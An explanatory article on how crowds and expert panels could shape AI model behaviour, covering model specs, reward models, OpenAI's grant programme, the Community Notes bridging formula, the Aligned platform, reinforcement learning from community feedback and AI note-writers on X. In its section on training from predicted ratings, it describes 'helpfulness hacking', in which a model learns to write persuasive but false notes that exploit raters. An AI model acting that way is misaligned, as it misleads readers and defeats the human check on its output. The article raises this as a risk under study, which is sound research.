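# Community notes and expert panels as ways to give people a say in how AI models behave

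## Who decides how an AI model behaves, and where outsiders can have a say

Democratic input to AI means any process by which people outside a company influence the rules or training of its AI model, whether the process only advises the company or binds it. Companies that build chatbots currently settle most questions about how the chatbots answer, from political disputes to medical worries. Two mechanisms for sharing those decisions have drawn particular interest. One is crowd annotation in the style of Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to posts. X shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The other is the expert panel, in which people with professional knowledge write rules, grade a model's answers or advise the company.

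### How a company sets a model's behaviour

A company shapes a chatbot's answers through training rather than by programming each one. The language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. The company then trains it further, in a stage called fine-tuning, until it gives the kind of answers the company wants. Human judgment enters this work at four points: a written document, people's ratings of answers, a second model that imitates those ratings, and graded tests. One example can illustrate all four. A user writes that standing up too quickly makes them dizzy and unable to see, and asks what is wrong.

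A model specification, which some companies call a constitution, is a document in which a company states how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a first draft in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) and has revised it several times. The revision of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Its rival Anthropic also uses a written constitution, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes.

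OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits, developers who build applications on the model steer it within those limits, and users steer it within whatever room remains, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the October 2026 text with its predecessor and finds this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

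The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the model to give people information on medical, legal and financial matters, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would best give, and to add a short disclaimer. In one example, a user asks about feeling dizzy when standing up. The approved answer explains that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure (orthostatic hypotension), suggests getting up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the episodes are sudden or frequent. Replying only "You have orthostatic hypotension" violates the rule. Excessive caution does too. A companion example about buying shares marks as wrong an answer that does little more than decline to advise. OpenAI gave the rule "developer" authority, so a firm building a medical application could switch it off with an explicit instruction, but a user could not.

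A few days after that version appeared, rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported OpenAI's reply that the model's behaviour had not changed.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the rules for its models' behavior. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording. The public can comment, and OpenAI credits outside feedback with many changes since the first release. Writing the rules is the most visible stage at which outsiders can have a say. For example, a crowd could vote on whether a chatbot may name a likely diagnosis, or a panel of physicians could draft the sentence about when to recommend a doctor.

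A sentence in a document has no effect on a model until someone trains the model to follow it. When the first Model Spec came out, OpenAI had not yet used it in that form for training. The company offered it as a guideline for researchers and for the AI trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI's new Model Spec reveals more*, from May 2024. In that technique, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A rater who reads two replies to the dizziness question might favour the confident one because it sounds helpful, while a physician might mark it down because it leaves out the warning signs. The company therefore influences the outcome when it chooses and instructs the raters.

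People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. In the standard version the reward model assigns each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of one point gives about 73 per cent. Fine-tuning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

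The formula involves a political choice that is easy to miss. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the blunt diagnosis and 40 per cent prefer the careful answer. A reward model that fits these ratings will score the blunt answer about 0.4 points higher, and training will shift the chatbot toward bluntness for every user. The score would be the same whether the 40 per cent were a random mix of raters or all the doctors in the pool. A company could combine the ratings differently, for instance by bridging, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree with one another, rather than items with the most votes. It could also give part of the scoring to a panel, which would write the criteria that a good medical answer must meet.

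The last step is graded testing, in which a company gives the model a fixed set of prompts and marks its answers, before a release and often afterwards. OpenAI published one such set, Model Spec Evals, with its March 2026 account. It is meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. These tests matter because models fall short of the text. CNA reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

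To test a model's answers about dizziness, physicians could write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. An answer might earn some points for mentioning blood pressure and more for explaining when to see a doctor, and lose points for claiming certainty. A crowd could grade the same answers on whether an ordinary reader understands them and finds them useful. In either case, the company still has to decide what score is good enough for release and what to do about a model that misses it.

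### OpenAI's grant programme of 2023

Crowd rating and expert judgment both entered OpenAI's plans through a past grant programme. On 25 May 2023, the company's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting people outside the company decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. The call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and ultimately decides on an outcome in a transparent way.

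In notes to the call, OpenAI said deliberation should help people understand one another's views and reconsider their own. The decision could come from elected representatives, a majority vote or a random sample of the population, among other methods. OpenAI left open who should take part, but said that questions about technology and children might need domain experts such as educators and psychologists. It also listed approaches that inspired it, including Community Notes, Wikipedia and several organisations that run citizens' assemblies or online deliberations.

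Neither a Community Notes crowd nor an expert panel fully meets the definition. Community Notes contributors volunteer, so they aren't selected to represent the population, and they can rate a note without discussing it. A panel of physicians may deliberate at length, but it represents only a profession. Both mechanisms were introduced as possible parts of a democratic process, and much of the later debate was about whether those parts add up to one.

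Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish its findings and code. OpenAI suggested eight policy questions, including under what conditions, if any, AI assistants should be allowed to give medical, financial or legal advice, which is a general version of the dizzy user's question. The company limited the grants to model behaviour so that it could compare versions of a model trained under different policies. It said it cared more about finding better methods for answering the questions than about the particular answers. It also named risks, including manipulation by special interests, poorly informed participants and "participation washing", a term for consultation that mainly makes a decision look inclusive.

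OpenAI received nearly 1,000 grant applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winning teams, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024). The winners included the Aligned platform, which applied a Community Notes-style algorithm to guidelines for AI; the Case Law project, which asked experts to judge sample cases; and Collective Dialogues, which looked for policies with support across political groups.

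The general lessons were mostly cautionary. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach people's more stable values, and sensitive or frequent enough to catch real changes of mind. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that the more optimistic participants tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. An online crowd, which is the cheapest kind to assemble, may therefore approve of more than the wider public would. OpenAI's summary contains no figures for either effect, so their size is unclear.

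Most teams struggled to recruit people with little access to digital technology. In the Philippines, the team from the news organisation Rappler had difficulty transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other local languages with speech-recognition tools. Under majority voting, a small group with strong convictions could end up with a result it firmly rejected. Still, after deliberating, many participants were more hopeful that the public could help guide AI.

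OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models. Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, explained its aims in an April 2024 talk, *Collective Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024). He borrowed a framework that separates four meanings of "democratising AI": wider use, wider participation in development, a wider share of the profits, and wider influence over governance. Lee treated governance as the foundation because, even when a free version of a chatbot widens use, somebody still decides whether to keep offering it. He gave both principled and commercial reasons for sharing governance. He argued that no small group can be trusted always to choose well for everyone else, that models suited to local contexts sell better, and that models that behave as people want give legislators less reason for severe action.

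### Three distinctions

In its 2023 call, OpenAI defined a process in which participants "ultimately decide on an outcome", but stated that the results were not meant to bind the company, "at least for now". Participants could decide what to recommend, while OpenAI still decided how the model behaved. OpenAI also kept the final decision in *Collective alignment* (2025), its later survey of about 1,000 people, adopting some of the proposed changes and setting others aside after internal review. A panel of physicians that recommends a rule on diagnosis has a different kind of influence from one whose approval OpenAI would need before releasing a medical feature, even if the members and meetings are the same.

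Physicians know more than a random sample of users about questions of medical fact, such as whether dizziness on standing usually comes from a drop in blood pressure. But medical training does not settle questions of value, such as how much risk of a mistaken self-diagnosis is worth accepting so that people who cannot afford a doctor get a useful answer. OpenAI uses a similar distinction to explain why a more capable model would still need written rules. The company argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but does not by itself determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

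Real rules mix questions of fact with questions of value. The instruction to avoid "definitive advice" depends on a guess about how people react to a confident answer and on a view of how far a company should protect adults from their own decisions. Anyone who wants experts to decide the factual questions and the public to decide the value questions has to separate them first.

A body is legitimate if it has the right to decide, though people disagree about whether that right comes from consent, fair representation, competence or law. Its perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that it has this right, even when they dislike a decision. Surveys can measure that acceptance, but establishing the right itself takes argument. OpenAI was describing perceived legitimacy, for example, when it reported that the public saw one grant team's mix of AI and human steps as trustworthy and legitimate.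 In 2025 OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey, but acknowledged that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough of it because people find such parts harder to interpret.

Public acceptance of a process may not match how fair it is or how much it changes. A company could win broad acceptance with a well-publicised consultation that changed nothing, and a fair panel could be distrusted because few people had heard of it.

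Supporters of consulting a diverse crowd argue that agreement among people who usually disagree is a fairer guide to how a model should behave than the judgment of a company's staff. Supporters of expert panels respond that in fields such as medicine and law, the people who set the rules must be able to recognise a dangerous answer. Others would have the public decide on aims and trade-offs, and specialists turn them into rules and tests. Critics of consultation argue that neither a crowd nor a panel is democratic as long as the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers.

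## The case for a diverse crowd: how Community Notes works

The case for consulting a diverse crowd relies heavily on Community Notes, which already runs at scale. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built it, recall in the interview *The Making of Community Notes* that they opened the pilot to 500 people in January 2021, when it was still called Birdwatch. Andreou and Sirivianos report in *Two Fault Lines* (2026) that by June 2026 the public data held ratings by more than a million people on 2.3 million notes, counting only those with enough ratings to analyse. Meta, TikTok and Google now run or test similar systems.

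To run Community Notes, X had to find a way to turn thousands of conflicting ratings into one decision without letting the larger camp win every time. Any AI company polling the public would face the same problem, though setting a chatbot's behaviour is a much bigger matter than adding a note to a post.

### From request to display

Suppose someone posts a two-year-old video of a bombing and presents it as footage from yesterday. Any user can request a note. If enough people do, X alerts contributors whose earlier notes earned good ratings, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the system's first four years. Since February 2026, a request from an existing contributor has also prompted an AI model to draft a note, which contributors then rate and improve (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment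 allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026).

Contributors need an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. At first they can only rate notes. Their "rating impact" rises when their rating of a note matches the status the note eventually receives, and falls when it does not. They can start writing notes once their rating impact reaches 5. This encourages careful rating, but it also rewards people for guessing what everyone else will conclude.

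The writer answers a few questions about whether and why the post is misleading, then writes the note, usually a sentence or two with links to sources. X hides the writer's identity. The first design displayed names, partly on the theory that credentials would build trust, but early contributors did not want their names on a correction of, say, a president's tweet. Baxter and colleagues came to believe that readers should judge a note by its sources instead of its author's reputation, which is nearly the opposite of how an expert panel works.

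At first, only other contributors can see a new note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as incorrect information or biased language. Contributors choose which notes to rate. Many rate notes they see in their own feeds, while others respond to notifications or browse the "Needs Your Help" page.

X's software then assigns a status. A note that is "Currently Rated Helpful" appears under the post for all users, while a note marked "Currently Rated Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings" is not shown publicly. According to X's documentation, as revised in March 2025, a note must wait at least 30 minutes before it can appear, and up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that it would soon lose its helpful status. X recalculates the status as ratings arrive and locks it after two weeks.

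Few notes reach the public. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford researchers and X's team, found that 59.7 per cent of all ratings in data from January 2025 were "helpful", yet only 7.9 per cent of notes had helpful status. Part of this gap arises because some notes attract too few ratings, and the rest comes from how X combines the ratings.

### The model

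X codes each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula that still forms the core of the system. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is a baseline, reflecting how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. A generous rater has a positive value and a harsh one a negative value.
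- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they lean opposite ways.
- i_n is the helpfulness score, the part of a note's ratings that the other terms leave unexplained. X uses this number to decide whether to show the note.

Film recommendation services use the same kind of formula, in a technique called matrix factorisation. The product f_u · f_n is the most useful part for them, because they can use it to find films that suit a particular viewer. X estimates that product so it can set it aside, leaving only the appeal that a shared viewpoint cannot explain.

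The software estimates all the values together from the ratings, without any data entered about people's politics. It places people who rate the same notes alike close to one another on a line. Positions on this line match the political left and right fairly closely, though Andreou and Sirivianos argue that a single line misses a further disagreement over trust in institutions.

### Four notes worked through

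To simplify the formula, suppose that μ is 0.5, every rater has neutral leniency (i_u = 0), and there are only two viewpoints, +1 and −1. For each note, the algorithm then chooses the two numbers, i_n and f_n, that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the actual ones. The prediction is 0.5 + i_n + f_n for raters on the +1 side and 0.5 + i_n − f_n for raters on the −1 side. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

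| Note | Helpful ratings, +1 side | Helpful ratings, −1 side | Overall approval | f_n | i_n | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | no ratings | 100% | undetermined | undetermined | undefined |
| B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Notes C and D have the same overall approval, so a simple vote could not tell them apart. For note C, the predictions have to be 1 on one side and 0 on the other, which happens only if f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0, so viewpoint accounts for all of its support. For note D, both sides average 0.75, so viewpoint accounts for none of its support and the extra 0.25 goes to the helpfulness score. That is still below 0.40, and only note B passes.

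With two viewpoints like these, i_n equals the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.5. The number of people on each side doesn't affect the score, so note C would still score zero if 600 raters on the +1 side praised it instead of six. A note passes if the two approval rates average at least 90 per cent, for example 90 and 90, or 100 and 80.

Max-min agreement, the last column of the table, is a simpler way to favour approval across a divide. It takes the approval rate in each group and keeps the lowest. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write it as

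a_min(s, 𝒢) = min { a(s, G) : G ∈ 𝒢 },

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, and 𝒢 is the set of groups. It puts the four notes in much the same order, but the two measures can part company. A note with approval rates of 100 and 80 gets the same helpfulness score as one with 90 and 90, while max-min agreement prefers the second, at 0.9 against 0.8.

Max-min agreement also requires someone to name the groups beforehand, whereas the Community Notes formula finds the divide in the ratings. Konya and colleagues used both methods between April and July 2024 in online dialogues with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, building on a method first developed under OpenAI's grant programme. They expected unequal numbers from the different sides and did not want to turn anyone away to balance them, so a headcount would have been unfair.

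Max-min agreement alone could eliminate a statement that had support on both sides of the main divide. Once the organisers also divided people by age, gender and religiosity, one low figure in a single subgroup, perhaps a mistaken prediction, was enough to do this. They therefore kept statements that did well on either measure, used a language model to merge them into clearer wording, and put the results to a final vote. Every resulting joint statement received at least 84 per cent agreement on each side.

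### Why thinly rated notes score low

Note A still has no score. Six people on one side like it and nobody on the other side has rated it, so any pair of values that adds up to 0.5 fits perfectly. The note might be excellent (i_n = 0.5) or merely partisan (f_n = 0.5). X resolves such cases through regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large values. As Wojcik and colleagues give it, the fitting procedure minimises, over all observed ratings r,

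Σ [ (r − predicted rating)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²) ],

with λ_i = 0.15 and λ_f = 0.03.

The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the explanation of note A with the lowest penalty is mostly viewpoint, with f_n of about 0.42 and i_n of about 0.08. Until people on the other side rate the note, the model attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues chose these weights because they considered it worse to show a poor note than to miss a good one.

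Regularisation also deflates the score of a note with few ratings, even one that everybody likes. In the live system the penalty on a note's score stays the same size however many ratings the note has, while the evidence in its favour grows with each rating. Suppose raters of neutral leniency, drawn evenly from both sides, all call a note helpful. Its score is then

i_n = (1 − μ) × k / (k + P),

where k is the number of ratings and P is the weight of the penalty. The penalty works like P extra ratings that suggest nothing special about the note.

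Selvam and colleagues explain that X scales the penalty by the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset. That average was about 69 in January 2025, which makes P roughly 0.15 × 69, or 10. With μ at 0.17, the value used in their simulations, five unanimous ratings give a score of about 0.27, ten give 0.41 and fifty give 0.69. These estimates are rough because X discards some notes and raters before fitting the model. They suggest that a note needs at least about ten ratings to reach the public in practice, although five are formally enough for it to receive a status.

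The original system marked a note "not helpful" if it scored −0.08 or below. Selvam and colleagues set that cut-off at −0.05. Notes that score between the "helpful" and "not helpful" cut-offs need more ratings.

### Later changes to the scoring

Even in 2022, X filtered raters as well as using the formula. It ran the formula once to give notes provisional labels, removed raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time, and then ran the formula again without them. Together with a similar test for note writers, this step removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. The final decision therefore rests with a narrower group than everyone who rates notes, chosen partly for having agreed with the formula's first results.

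Besides the core model, X now fits versions for particular topics and groups of contributors, as well as an "expansion" version, and combines the results. All of them still use a single viewpoint factor, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. X also blocks notes whose own viewpoint factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, so note C would fail this test too. A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the line, and sometimes more.

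X also checks for suspicious ratings by searching for accounts that rate in step with one another and by recalculating scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. In 2026 Selvam and colleagues described another check that X had already introduced. The software recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. People who seek out a particular note to help get it shown have less influence on the second score.

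Each layer addresses a real weakness, but together they have turned a one-line rule into a procedure that few contributors could explain. This is a drawback in a system that people are asked to trust because they can see how it works.

### The supporters' argument

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, and so making room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Bridging-based ranking applies this aim to algorithms that decide what people see. In practice, it usually ranks items by "diverse approval", as Community Notes does. Most social media feeds instead favour whatever attracts clicks and replies, which rewards posts that inflame one camp against another.

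The argument for judging notes by diverse approval starts from the claim that a plain majority vote rewards the larger or better organised faction. X experienced this directly during the pilot, when a note counted as helpful if at least 84 per cent of its raters said so. That standard was demanding, but a lopsided crowd could meet it. Mohammadi and colleagues recount that contributors tended to approve notes by political allies and reject notes by opponents, and that they sorted themselves into two clusters.

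X replaced the 84 per cent rule with the bridging formula on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Contributors criticised one another more after the change, but split less neatly into two hostile camps. The share of negative interactions rose from 0.320 to 0.390, while the measure of division into camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649. The same pattern held among contributors active in both periods. The contributor base was growing at the time, so the new formula may not be the only cause. The new rule favoured broader agreement but labelled fewer notes.

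Before the switch, Twitter's researchers had tested the two approaches on readers. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes picked by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes picked by the 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

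These figures probably overstate how well the chosen algorithm performed, because the team used the same survey to select it. In a second survey, in April 2022, the effect was about 26 per cent. That survey included notes scoring somewhat below the display threshold and had no comparison with the 84 per cent rule. There is better evidence that bridging notes appealed to both parties, with the larger gain among the people most inclined to distrust fact-checking.

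Supporters also argue that approval across a divide is hard to fake. A thousand allied accounts can swamp an ordinary poll, but the bridging formula attributes most of their support to shared viewpoint, the f_u · f_n term. Selvam and colleagues show that a coordinated group can still manufacture agreement by first building up rating histories on both sides, though this is harder than flooding a poll.

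Baxter and colleagues go further and treat such approval as a sign of accuracy, reasoning that long-standing opponents tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. The formula identifies notes that two camps both found helpful but does not check whether they are true, so evidence is needed to establish whether shared approval goes along with accuracy.

The remaining premise is openness. X publishes the code and data so that "anyone can audit" the system, according to its help page. This commitment shaped the choice of algorithm. Baxter and colleagues argue that simply adding up votes is too easy to exploit once the rules and votes are public.

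Outsiders use this access. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes a tool for searching both notes on display and notes still awaiting a decision. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings in about three hours on one rented graphics processor. In an earlier, smaller run, their estimated helpfulness scores almost perfectly separated the notes X had shown from those it had marked unhelpful. Few members of the public could check a company's internal rating of chatbot answers this way.

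The openness has limits. X keeps only the newest snapshot of the data online, and the file Andreou and Sirivianos used for their main analysis disappeared before they finished. X also does not release the notes' viewpoint factors, so researchers must estimate them again. Publishing the data helps attackers as well as auditors, although X delays the data by 48 hours.

### The veto objection

If a note needs approval from both sides, either side can block it. In the simplified model, even if everyone on one side approves, 80 per cent of the other side must approve too, so a little over a fifth of that side can keep the note from the public.

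Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a baseless claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The operator of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The sequence does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but a bridging rule requires agreement between people who usually disagree, and such appeals can try to break that agreement.

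X's team accepts that the rule works this way and defends it. If people who usually disagree cannot agree on a note, it does not appear, and Baxter and colleagues doubt that such a note would have informed many people anyway. Showing it could also lead readers who found it biased to distrust later notes. A better-worded note might still pass. Any high threshold also lets a minority block notes. Under the old rule, 17 per cent of raters could do so, whatever their politics.

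This defence is strongest when doing nothing is harmless. But a misleading post without a note keeps misleading people, so a deadlock favours whoever posted it. Mohammadi and colleagues also report that notes on polarising subjects are the least likely to win approval, although Baxter and colleagues point out that most of the notes people see are about such subjects.

The difficulty is greater for an AI model. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to respond to a question somehow, even if only by refusing. If the public cannot agree on a rule about naming likely diagnoses, the company's existing rule stays in force, so a group that vetoes a new rule is in effect voting for the existing one. A company could avoid this deadlock by adopting whichever rival rule scores highest on max-min agreement, with no minimum score. This would always produce a rule, though sometimes one that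 a large part of some group dislikes.

### The blandness objection

A text can avoid offending anyone by saying very little. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, a group of academics and members of X's team, worry that AI models writing notes would settle on a single "optimally inoffensive" style because it reliably passes. A chatbot trained to please every camp could develop a similar style.

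Supporters reply that bridging is different from making people agree. Ovadya and Thorburn write that it aims to improve conflict without interfering in the substance of civic disputes, and that people can understand their opponents better while keeping their own beliefs. The wording of the question also helps, because Community Notes contributors judge whether a note is helpful, and a person can find a correction helpful without liking its political implications.

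Experience with notes gives this reply some support. Baxter's example of a note that opponents accept even on the most divisive topics, the one about the old bombing video, is specific and flatly contradicts the post. Raters do penalise emotional language, but a short factual correction loses little without it.

The subject of a note may matter more than its tone. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 27.2 per cent of notes about scams and fraud but 6.7 per cent of notes about immigration. They did not test wording, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the immigration notes failed because they were too blunt. The figures do fit a simpler explanation, that people agree most easily on subjects where they already had little disagreement.

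That is less reassuring for chatbots, which people also ask about abortion, religion and how much risk to take with their health. Pointing to an old video can't settle these questions. An answer that all sides tolerate could describe the dispute fairly or evade it, and a high bridging score would not show which. OpenAI's Model Spec already rules out excessive caution, so relying on bridging alone could lead the company to reward replies that break its own rules.

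Li and colleagues propose rewarding AI models for novelty in style or framing as well as for predicted approval. In their proposal, the people who design the training would decide how much approval to give up for how much novelty.

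## Applying crowd ratings to AI guidelines and models

Crowd ratings can influence an AI model at two stages. People can rate proposed rules, which a company then trains its model to follow, or they can rate the model's writing, and the company can train on those ratings directly. A small platform called Aligned tried having people rate rules in 2023. X has since become the main testing ground for rating AI writing, because AI models now draft a large share of its Community Notes and volunteers rate the drafts.

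### Rating rules: the Aligned platform

Energize AI, a start-up founded by Ethan Shaotran, then a Harvard student, used one of OpenAI's 2023 grants to build Aligned, a public platform for writing a constitution. In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) complained that the large AI companies often gathered outside views behind closed doors, and offered the platform as an alternative.

Any participant could propose a guideline for how a model should behave. An AI tool then refined the wording and removed partisan language, according to *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes on the grant teams' presentations. Participants rated the guidelines, and a bridging formula selected the ones that entered the constitution. The editing probably helped proposals pass, but it also gave a language model some influence over the rules for such models.

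Energize AI (2023) published the selection code, which closely follows the Community Notes formula but scores guidelines instead of notes. To enter the constitution, a guideline needed a score above 0.375, at least five ratings, and approval from at least 80 per cent of the people who rated it.

Five ratings is a low minimum, and Energize AI also changed the scoring in a way that makes it easier for a guideline with few ratings to score well. X uses a fixed penalty, which holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. The penalty in Energize AI's code grows with the number of ratings, so it has the same effect on every guideline. With a baseline of 0.5 and raters of neutral leniency, a guideline that everyone likes scores 0.5 / 1.15, or about 0.43, whether five people rated it or 500. The code also lacks X's later requirement of several helpful ratings from each side.

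In initial tests, 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93 per cent overall support. If that figure is an average across the accepted guidelines, it is high partly because the 80 per cent rule had already removed guidelines with less support. Showing the finished list to people who had no part in choosing it would have been a stronger test. The code collects demographic data from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, so at least some of the 680 probably came from there. Other grant teams had found that online recruits tended to be more optimistic about AI.

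The attendee at the demo day asked whether the method made any adjustment for minorities or just counted numbers. A bridging formula protects the smaller side of the main divide in the ratings, but not a group that is too small or too scattered to form a side, such as people with a rare illness who object to a rule about medical advice. Another question in the notes was how to answer someone who says they never voted for these principles. The reply was that everything would be open source, which lets that person inspect the process but doesn't give them a vote.

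In January 2024 OpenAI announced that it would run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes to help steer its models. A year later Energize AI was offering scheduling assistance and Shaotran was working on Elon Musk's effort to control US federal spending, according to The Almanac's *Gunn High grad part of Musk's effort to control federal spending* (2025). No AI company is known to have trained a model on Aligned's guidelines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers community governance of AI, concludes that the major developers have explored democratic approaches but have not meaningfully adopted them.

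### Training on predicted ratings

A constitution affects a model only if a company trains on it. Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) skips the written rules and trains a model to produce text that a diverse community of raters is predicted to find helpful. Li and colleagues proposed it in June 2025, with AI-written Community Notes in mind. It adapts the usual reward-model training, which often relies on a small group of raters, and it has four steps:

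1. Contributors with different viewpoints rate notes, as they already do on X.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these ratings. Given a new note, the reward model predicts how each of several kinds of rater would rate it.
3. Software combines the predictions, using the Community Notes formula, into the helpfulness score that the note could expect.
4. The developer fine-tunes the language model, with the expected score as the reward, so that high-scoring notes become more likely.

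Suppose the community has two groups, one four times the size of the other. The reward model predicts that the larger group would give draft 1 an average rating of 0.95 and the smaller group would give it 0.45, while both groups would give draft 2 an average of 0.80. Across all raters, draft 1 averages 0.85 and draft 2 averages 0.80. The simplified Community Notes formula takes the mean of the two groups' average ratings and subtracts 0.5, which gives draft 1 a score of 0.20 and draft 2 a score of 0.30. Ordinary training would therefore push the model toward draft 1, while RLCF would push it toward draft 2.

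The developer could train the reward model to predict the final score directly, which would be simpler. But if the model predicts each group's ratings separately, people can see which groups are likely to object to a draft, and the developer can change the rule for combining the ratings without collecting new ones.

Of the several risks Li and colleagues describe, the most serious is that a model might learn to write persuasive but false notes. Raters reward notes that look accurate and neutral, and if what looks accurate differs even slightly from what is accurate, training will push the model to exploit the difference. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling plausible evidence for almost any claim. Studies showing that human-written notes are usually accurate would not rule this out, because the people who wrote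 them were not optimising against a model of their raters.

Another risk is uniform, inoffensive writing. It could also drive away human writers, whose varied notes might help a model learn something new.

The third risk is overload, because an AI model can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. If ratings are spread too thinly, important notes may never get enough of them. Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes when the same claim reappears, and giving raters AI assistants, perhaps one that argues against a note and another that argues for it. Reusing notes saves effort, but a note may not fit a similar post that means something different. Assistants could help raters spot a false source, but they would also make the human check depend partly on AI.

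Under the proposal, people would still rate every note and so decide whether X showed it. That safeguard is part of Community Notes, not RLCF, so a chatbot trained with RLCF would answer users without people rating each reply first.

### AI note-writers on X

X admitted the first AI note-writer on 2 September 2025. Outsiders connect their software to an interface that supplies posts and accepts proposed notes. Contributors see a label identifying these notes as AI-generated and rate them under the same rules as human-written notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system limits what these writers can submit.

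A new AI writer must first pass a trial called earn-in. Software checks its 50 most recent notes, which contributors do not yet see. At least 95 per cent must contain working links, and at least 98 per cent must be free of apparent harassment or abuse. A small model trained on past ratings then estimates how helpful contributors would find each note. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score better than the weakest fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30 per cent may score as low as the weakest twentieth. Of 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active in June 2026.

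After earn-in, the daily quota depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (shown notes − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

A writer with 15 shown notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided ones has a hit rate of 10 per cent, which allows 50 notes a day. The limit rises to 200 at 15 per cent and to its maximum of 500 at 20 per cent. If contributors reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its limit falls to two a day. The main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer isn't penalised for covering obscure posts.

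Most people would do badly by this standard. Human writers average a 10.4 per cent success rate and a 9.0 per cent rejection rate on comparable notes, and the difference gives them a hit rate of 1.4 per cent. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day. X can be this strict because a human writer adds little work to the system, while an AI writer could use up the volunteers' time.

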